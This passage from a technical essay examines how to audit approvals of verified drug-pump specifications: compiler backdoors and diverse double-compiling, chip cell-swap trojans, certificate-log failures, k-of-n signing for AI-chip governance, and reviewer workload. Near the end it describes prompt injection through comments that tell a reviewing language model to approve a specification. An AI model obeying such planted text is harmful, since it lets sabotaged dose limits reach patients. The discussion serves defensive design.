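- Compile the same source again, this time with the intermediate compiler.
- Compare the final result with the suspect binary, bit for bit.

The intermediate binary will differ from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely choose the same machine instructions. But if both binaries are faithful translations of the same source, they behave the same way. In Wheeler's example, two compilers translate a program that prints the value of 2 + 2 into different binaries, and both binaries print 4. A compiler's output is itself a binary, so two faithful versions of one compiler must produce identical binaries from identical source. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's backdoor, the final binary lacks it and won't match the suspect one.

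The main assumption is that the second compiler contains nothing that would affect this test. It can be slow or have a backdoor aimed at something else. It can even be kept secret, which would make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for. The second compiler must also support every language feature that the source uses, the suspect compiler must always give the same output for the same input, and the computer that runs the test must be trustworthy.

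Wheeler proved formally that a match under these assumptions means that the binary corresponds to its source. He also tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, which much of the Linux world uses. With GCC, he and a colleague succeeded only after many attempts that they thought should have worked. A match does not show that the source is harmless, so the method would not have caught the xz backdoor, which uncorrupted compilers compiled faithfully.

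For a proof checker, an auditor would first test the compiler this way and then use it to rebuild the checker. The test is difficult if the checker's language has only one complete compiler. Go's developers avoid this problem by never requiring a compiler to build itself. According to the 2023 post, anyone can start with Go 1.4, which is written in C, use it to build Go 1.5, and continue to the current version. An auditor who does this still has to trust a C compiler.

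### Starting from 357 bytes

Auditors can also build a compiler from something small enough to check by hand. GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, used to start its builds from about 250 MB of ready-made binaries, which the project's *Guix Reduces Bootstrap Seed by 50%* calls "practically non-auditable". The developers halved that amount, and in 2023 they announced a starting point of 357 bytes in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*.

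The 357-byte program, hex0, only reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores comments, and writes the corresponding bytes. If its input contains "58", it writes the byte with that value, which is a processor instruction. GNU Guix counts the program as source code because its text and its binary are the same bytes in two notations. A reviewer can read the commented text, remove the comments, and convert the digits with ordinary tools. Starting with hex0, each program builds a slightly more capable one until a full compiler exists.

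This removes the large binary in which Thompson's backdoor could hide, but reviewers still have to read the source of every step. Guix also kept one prebuilt program, a version of the Guile interpreter that directs the build. The operating system and processor that run the first steps need to be trustworthy too. The chain supports only 32-bit and 64-bit PC processors under Linux, so a pump with a different processor would need a compiler that runs on a PC and produces code for the pump.

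The method is spreading slowly. Wire Jansen ported it to another Linux distribution, NixOS, as part of a bachelor's thesis. The port landed on 28 January 2026 (Nieuwenhuizen, 2026, *Please review the draft for January's report*).

### When the checker is a chip

If the proof checker is a circuit, outsiders can't rebuild it without a chip factory. Even with one, they couldn't compare the two chips by hash, so someone has to open the chip and inspect it.

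Designers assemble most digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function. They send the layout to an outside factory, where an attacker can replace one cell with another of the same size. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied how well inspectors can detect such replacements. They used electron microscope images of four real chips, each with six replaced cells, from a 2023 experiment by Puschner and colleagues. The images show tiny metal connections as bright dots, and their new software compares the dots in each cell with the pattern expected from the design.

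| Feature size | Found in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The overall detection rate rose from 21 of 24 to 24 of 24. The thousands of false alarms at 65 nm occurred because the software misclassified bright spots in the images as connections.

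The perfect score is misleading because the 2023 experiment didn't use the replacements that are hardest to see. Some cells with opposite functions have identical dot patterns. In the 90 nm chip, one XOR cell, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, looks the same as an XNOR cell, which outputs 1 when they are equal. Dorschel and colleagues found one indistinguishable pair at 40 nm and five at 28 nm.

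They then designed an attack on Ibex, an open-source processor. Replacing just two cells in the 28 nm layout made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They never manufactured this chip, and ordinary tests could reveal the fault as soon as a program did something it shouldn't be allowed to do. In a proof checker, a careless replacement would be even more obvious. If the circuit that compares two statements had an XOR where it needed an XNOR, it would reject matching statements, and valid proofs would fail. A saboteur who wanted a secret trigger would have to replace many more cells.

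Designers can defend against look-alike cells by leaving them out of the chip. When Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine cell types involved, its area increased by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker can still insert one of those cells, but it will no longer look like the cell it replaces.

The inspection assumes the design was trustworthy when it left the designers, and it doesn't cover subtler changes, such as altering the chemical treatment of the silicon. Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defense against a factory with unlimited freedom to cheat.

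Inspection also destroys the chip, so the one in the patient's pump has never been inspected. If the attacker changed the layout for the whole production run, inspecting a single chip is enough to detect the change. But if only one chip in 100 is bad, a perfect inspection of 20 random chips has an 18% chance of finding a bad one (1 − 0.99²⁰), and auditors would have to destroy about 300 to reach 95%.

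However, if the developer publishes the controller's proof, auditors or anyone else can repeat the chip's check by running the proof through a different checker on an ordinary computer. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to keep a forged proof out of public view and send it only to the targeted pump.

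## What would reviewers need to see, and who could judge it?

Anyone with a computer can rerun a published proof, but to decide whether an approval is harmless, a reviewer needs something to compare it with. Browsers use website certificates to check that a web server belongs to a certain domain. The domain's owner can compare the certificate log with their own list of requests, and any extra entry is wrong. Reviewers of safety specifications can't do the same, because nobody has a list of all the harmless ones.

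Even people who have such a list often don't check the logs. According to Google, most domain owners don't look for certificates they never requested. In 2025, it turned out that a company that itself runs certificate logs had missed unauthorized certificates for more than a year.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the numeric addresses of websites. A certificate for 1.1.1.1 lets a device confirm that it has reached Cloudflare and not an impostor. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve such certificates without Cloudflare's permission and submitted them to the public logs.

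Cloudflare also runs a service that warns customers about unauthorized certificates for their domains. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why its own monitoring failed. The system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare has too many names and certificates for its staff to review manually, and it hadn't built good enough filters. It also hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy.

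Outsiders noticed the problem first, and one of them posted about a suspicious certificate on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then received two reports through its security-flaw disclosure program, but its staff misjudged both. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) told a public mailing list that three of the certificates were still valid, in *Mis-issued Certificates for SAN iPAddress:1.1.1.1 by Fina RDC 2020*. Cloudflare declared an incident that day, 69 minutes after its team picked up a mailing-list report.

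The entries weren't well disguised. One named a fictional organization called "TEST D.D.", and most of the other domains on the certificates, such as test11.hr, didn't exist. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly. It had revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour, but then issued more. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but couldn't verify Fina's statement that the secret keys had never left Fina's control.

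Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that look up addresses don't, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs. A log of approvals would have the same gap if any pumps accepted unlogged approvals.

Cloudflare could tell for certain whether a certificate was unauthorized by checking whether it had requested it, but it still received too many alerts to handle. A signing authority could run a similar check on its own log, probably more easily because it would sign far fewer entries. But the check would find only approvals the authority never meant to give.

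### Four claims in one approval

In Google TrustFabric's PhoneCo example, each type of false claim has its own consequences. If PhoneCo's staff find a hash they don't recognize, they assume someone has stolen the signing key, so they replace it. If a security company finds malware in a genuine release, it tells the press and the regulators, and the regulators may fine PhoneCo.

Approvals for the drug pump make four main claims.

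| Claim | Who can check it | How | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority meant to approve this text | The authority's staff | Compare the log with the record of decisions | The authority replaces its key |
| The new specification refines version 3 | Anyone with a solver | Repeat the comparison | Devices reject the entry |
| The proof checker's binary comes from this source | Anyone with the build tools | Rebuild it and compare hashes | The authority withdraws the approval |
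| The looser limit is justified | Clinicians and engineers | Study the evidence and examine the pump | The authority restores the old limit |

Suppose a thief steals the signing key and approves a ceiling of 0.20*w* mg an hour, twice the original. The authority's staff can recognize the forgery by checking their records, without medical knowledge. If an insider persuades the committee to approve the same ceiling, the staff will find the approval in their records. The insider might call the change a refinement, but any reviewer with a solver can refute that. If the insider admits that the limit is looser and offers a medical reason, the only remaining safeguard is clinicians' judgment.

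Claims also differ in how many reviewers they need. For PhoneCo, Google estimates that one party is enough to recognize a genuine hash or spot a duplicate version number, but it would like many security companies to look for malware. One honest person with a solver can expose a false claim of refinement, but two honest clinicians may disagree about a dose ceiling, and a third opinion doesn't necessarily settle it.

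The first specification for a new pump has no earlier version to refine, so reviewers can rely only on the tests for weak specifications and their own judgment. It therefore deserves more of their time than most revisions do.

### What the record has to contain

Reviewers can check these claims only if the log entry contains the evidence for them. The table shows a possible record for a revision that raises the pump's hourly ceiling from 0.10*w* to 0.12*w* mg. The clinical trial in it is invented.

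| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | The full specification, with every library it uses and the world model |
| Scope | This pump model, with this drug at this concentration |
| Predecessor | Hashes of version 3 and of the fixed baseline |
| Relation to version 3 | Declared weakening |
| Newly allowed | Up to 8.4 mg in an hour for a 70 kg patient, instead of 7 mg |
| Reason | In a trial with 400 patients, nobody needed help with breathing at this dose |
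| Tests | The cases that the specification should accept or reject, with the results |
| Build recipe | None, because no program changes |

The full text has to include the libraries, or someone could change the meaning of "24 hours" there without reviewers seeing it. The link to the predecessor stops the author from choosing an unusually lax old version for the comparison. For a refinement, the author would replace the reason with a proof that reviewers can recheck with software they choose. An approval of a proof checker needs the build recipe, which lists the source, the compiler and the settings.

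A solver should fill in the "newly allowed" field, because an author who wants the revision to look harmless could give a mild example, such as 7.1 mg in an hour. The solver can look for the largest dose that the new text allows and the old text forbade. For the earlier revision that assumed a working flow sensor, the solver would report that no limit applies during a sensor fault.

The reason should be specific enough that a critic could show it was wrong, unlike "experts consider this dose safe". A critic can check the statement about 400 patients against the trial's data, or ask whether those patients resemble the ones on the ward. They can also calculate how strong the evidence is. If the true risk of breathing trouble were 0.7%, a trial of 400 patients would have about a 6% chance of seeing no cases (0.993⁴⁰⁰), so the trial can't exclude a risk of that size with much confidence.

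A record like this describes a rule, but auditors may also want to know where people relied on it. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose a ledger for this. An AI system returns each answer with a proof that the answer complies with a rule published by a named authority. Before acting on the answer, the user enters a cryptographic commitment in an append-only ledger. The commitment covers the question, the specification, the answer, the proof, the time, and the version of the program that checked the proof. It hides these details until an audit and prevents the user from changing them once they are committed. The researchers built working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations.

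If hospitals kept such a ledger for their pumps, auditors who learned of a soundness bug could find every dosing decision that depended on the faulty checker. Hiding the details also protects patients' data. Hospitals shouldn't hide the specification itself, though, because reviewers have to read it before a pump relies on it. Avni and colleagues say they don't address whether a specification is correct, so their ledger would complement a log of approvals but not replace it.

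### What Apple shows to reviewers

The closest system in use may be Private Cloud Compute, the servers on which Apple runs AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, explains how devices decide which servers to trust. Apple records a fingerprint of all the servers' code in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose code matches a logged release can read it. Outsiders can download and examine each release.

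Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes tools that let researchers check that the log is consistent, run a release in a simulated server on a Mac, and modify the release to see what happens. Apple had already given outside auditors and selected researchers early access. A signing authority could similarly help its reviewers by publishing a simulated pump with the specification.

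Two of Apple's publication practices would be unsuitable for a log of approvals. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A device may therefore trust a release before outsiders can inspect it. With a similar delay, a pump could follow a lethal specification for three months before any independent reviewer read it. Apple also publishes source code for only some security-critical parts, so researchers have to study the rest as binaries, which takes much longer.

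Apple's reviewers have a fairly definite question to answer. The company promises, for instance, that its own staff can't read a user's data, and a researcher could disprove that by extracting some. There is no equally clear demonstration that a ceiling of 0.12*w* is too high.

In May 2026, Apple published proofs that its implementations of an encryption method and a signature method follow the US government standards FIPS 203 and 204. Outsiders can examine those proofs, but any flaw in the standards would also be in Apple's verified code.

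In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of this work would move to Google's data centers, which Apple doesn't control. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), Apple keeps a separate append-only ledger of every hardware component there. For any component that could leak user data, evidence about its software must also rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. An attacker who compromised only Intel, NVIDIA or Google would therefore fail. A pump could similarly require signatures from two bodies that review each approval separately.

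### Who has to sign, and for how long

A series of reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" develops such rules for AI chips. The proposed device adds a small processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, that monitors how the chip is used and can enforce a set of rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open who controls the rules, with candidates ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states.

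The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), suggests that a device accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* authorized parties have signed it. The required number can depend on the type of update. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while changing a setting within a fixed range might need a smaller one. For the pump, a proven refinement might need two of five signatures, and a declared weakening might need four.

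An update may also change who has to sign future updates. Suppose someone reduces the number of signatures required to weaken a specification from four to one. No dose limit changes, so a comparison of the specifications shows no difference, but a single signatory can now approve any dose. The log should mark such entries as a separate type and require at least as many signatures for them as the rule they replace required.

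The reports also discuss how to make old approvals expire. In Petrie and Aarne's version, a chip needs a new license periodically, and each license specifies the oldest software version it accepts. With a three-month license, a device can avoid a repair for three months. Shorter licenses spread repairs faster but create more work for the operators.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third report, describes a way to cheat when each version expires after a fixed period. After all parties agree on stricter rules, any party that can extend the old version alone can secretly do so for its own data centers. The chips there can't detect that a newer version exists. The report suggests requiring more signatures for an extension, having chips prove which version they run, or building signing hardware that can't produce conflicting signatures.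 The other parties could also see the secret extension if chips accepted only extensions in a public log and everyone saw the same log.

Expiry is riskier for a pump than for an AI chip, because a pump that locks when its license runs out stops treating the patient, while a locked chip delays somebody's computation. The reports propose a restrictive fallback that always remains available. For the pump, this might be a low dose that a nurse has to confirm every hour. As Petrie and Aarne point out, nobody can repair a flaw in an irrevocable fallback without the user's cooperation, so the signing authority would have to review it especially thoroughly.

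### Passing stricter versions at once

Under a simple rule, devices could adopt proven refinements immediately but would wait, say, 30 days for review before adopting declared weakenings. Authors would have no reason to lie about a weakening, because any solver would detect the lie. Reviewers would also have more time for the changes that need judgment.

But a refinement can still be harmful, like the revision that sets the maximum dose to zero. This kind of harm is a particular concern in the reports on AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a majority of states could slow down a type of chip that mainly one rival uses. Such a change only adds restrictions, so it would pass the comparison. The report considers an opposite "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. This would protect owners from abusive restrictions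 but also prevent new restrictions when evidence of a danger appears.

A better protection is to require a minimum service in the specification, such as the minimum dose the pump gives on a nurse's command, because deleting that requirement counts as a weakening and has to wait. Refinements also need the separate tests for conflicting requirements and leaks before they take effect.

Urgent repairs are harder to accommodate. Correcting a ceiling that someone mistyped as 0.01*w* is a tenfold weakening, so a 70 kg patient would get at most 0.7 mg an hour instead of 7 for the 30 days of the review. In the meantime, nurses might be able to give the drug by hand. If they can't, the authority could issue a temporary approval under stricter conditions:

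- It requires more signatures than an ordinary weakening.
- It can't exceed an outer limit that clinicians have already reviewed, such as 0.12*w*.
- It expires after 14 days, and the authority can't renew it until the review is complete.

An attacker will also claim that a change is urgent. These conditions limit the damage to 14 days and to doses that someone has examined before. Reviewers can investigate each temporary approval closely if a signing authority issues one a year, but if it issues one a week, temporary approval has become its normal procedure.

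Sometimes an author can split an urgent change. Suppose a revision stops the motor during a sensor fault and also raises the hourly ceiling. The new stop is a refinement and can take effect at once, while the higher ceiling waits for review.

Repairs to a proof checker need a different method, because a device shouldn't keep using a checker with a known soundness bug, but reviewers haven't yet examined the new version. The device can run both versions and accept a proof only if both accept it. The pair can't accept anything the old version would have rejected, so a backdoor in the new version helps an attacker only if the same proof also gets past the old one. The repair also blocks proofs that exploit the known bug. However, checking is slower, and the device rejects valid proofs that only one version can handle.

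### Two thousand hours

Nobody has measured how many approvals in such a log would be harmful, or how many of those an automatic check would find, but an invented example shows how much work reviewers might face. Suppose a log gets 1,000 entries in a year, four of which are harmful, and the check flags three of those four along with 10% of the harmless entries. Reviewers then have about 103 entries to examine, about 100 of them harmless. If a proper review takes 20 hours, they need about 2,060 hours to find at most three harmful entries, and the fourth takes effect without a review.

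| Entries reviewed | Number | Hours | Harmful entries among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged entries only | 103 | 2,060 | 3 |
| Flagged entries and a random tenth of the others | 193 | 3,860 | 3.1 on average |
| All entries | 1,000 | 20,000 | 4 |

A random sample is a poor way to find the fourth entry, because it nearly doubles the work and has only about a 10% chance of including that entry. Sampling may still deter a saboteur who would lose their career if caught once.

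Reviewing every entry takes nearly ten times as much work as reviewing only the flagged ones, but it would need only 12 or 13 full-time reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year. That may well be worth the money if the approvals govern hospital equipment across a country. At 100,000 entries a year, the same policy would need 1,250 reviewers, and few of them would have the right training.

A more precise check would save a lot of work. If it flagged only 2% of harmless entries, there would be about 23 flags and 460 hours of review. But the signing authority shouldn't reduce the number of flags by ignoring small weakenings, which can add up.

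Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they recognize 80% of harmful entries and wrongly reject 5% of harmless ones. They would then reject, on average, 2.4 harmful and 5 harmless entries from the 103 flagged, so about two-thirds of their rejections would be wrong. Authors could reasonably complain, and the authority might start to overrule the reviewers by habit.

Boredom makes this worse, because a reviewer who handles two flagged entries a week would meet a harmful one about every four months. Like Cloudflare's staff, reviewers would see mostly false alarms, but each would take 20 hours to check instead of a glance. The signing authority could occasionally submit a flawed specification to a test copy of the log to see whether reviewers notice. The reviewers must not know which log they are reading, and the authority must never sign the flawed text for real devices.

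### Who would read the flagged entries

Independent experts are the obvious choice, but someone has to pay them. In PhoneCo's case, security companies audit updates only occasionally because the work is manual and slow. Google suggests that the manufacturer, a competitor or a regulator could pay for a full audit of every update. A company that chooses and pays its own reviewers may stop hiring the strict ones, so it would be safer for the authority to charge a fee for each entry and assign reviewers at random. For a pump, a review team would probably need a clinician, an engineer who knows the pump, and someone who can read the formulas.

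Rival companies and states have a stronger motive to look for faults. A pump manufacturer has a commercial reason to read a rival's specifications closely, but also to object without good cause and delay the rival's product. States have similar conflicts of interest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would give a small group of major states a veto over updates, which makes abuse harder. However, a state could refuse every update until the others made concessions, and the least cautious state would decide how strict new rules can be. A state might also keep quiet about a flaw to exploit it.

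The log can limit the effect of malicious objections by handling evidence and opinion differently. Anyone may submit a counterexample that refutes a claimed refinement, a false proof that the checker accepts, or a rebuild that gives a different binary. If a computer confirms the evidence, the entry is blocked, regardless of who objected. An opinion, such as that the dose is too high, needs a public answer within a fixed time but doesn't automatically stop the approval, so a rival can cause only a limited delay with arguments alone.

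Paid bug hunters also work best on claims that a computer can test. Apple offers up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on Private Cloud Compute with arbitrary privileges, and up to $100,000 for running code that the server doesn't report to users' devices. In October 2025, Apple raised the top reward in its general bounty program to $2 million and introduced "flags" that let researchers demonstrate a flaw objectively. A proof of False would do the same for a flaw in a proof checker. No such flag exists for a dose ceiling, so the hunter and the authority would have to argue over whether the entry was harmful.

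The rewards would also have to cover the time spent reading harmless entries. If a bug hunter values an hour at $100 and each entry takes 20 hours, reading the 103 flagged entries costs $206,000. If three of them are harmful, the reward for each of those three would have to be about $69,000 for the hunter to break even. Reading the other 897 entries to find the one remaining harmful entry would cost nearly $1.8 million. Someone also has to read the reports. Cloudflare had a reporting program in 2025 but still mishandled both early warnings about 1.1.1.1.

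Language models are the only candidates that could cheaply read every entry, including those the check passed. But they raise many false alarms. In the test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, only about a quarter of GPT-5.2's alarms were correct. Errors were much more common in that test than harmful entries are in this example, so the share of correct alarms would be lower here. If a model flagged the one harmful entry but also falsely flagged 10% of the 897 remaining entries, people would have to spend about 1,800 hours on its alarms to find the harmful one, about a tenth of the time it would take to read them all.

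Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested for errors in general, not for flaws planted to escape that model. The signing authority could keep its choice of model secret, or use several from different companies, to stop saboteurs from trying out their drafts on the same model first. An attacker could also use a comment in the specification to tell the model to approve it. Software should remove comments before the model reads the formulas, and a person should read the comments separately.

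Using a model to find evidence is safer than letting it decide. If it produces an example in which a specification permits 50 mg in an hour, a solver can check that example. Ruling out a wrong one then takes a few seconds of computing time instead of 20 hours of a clinician's time. If the model finds nothing, there is no example to check, so the entry should get the same review as if no model had read it.
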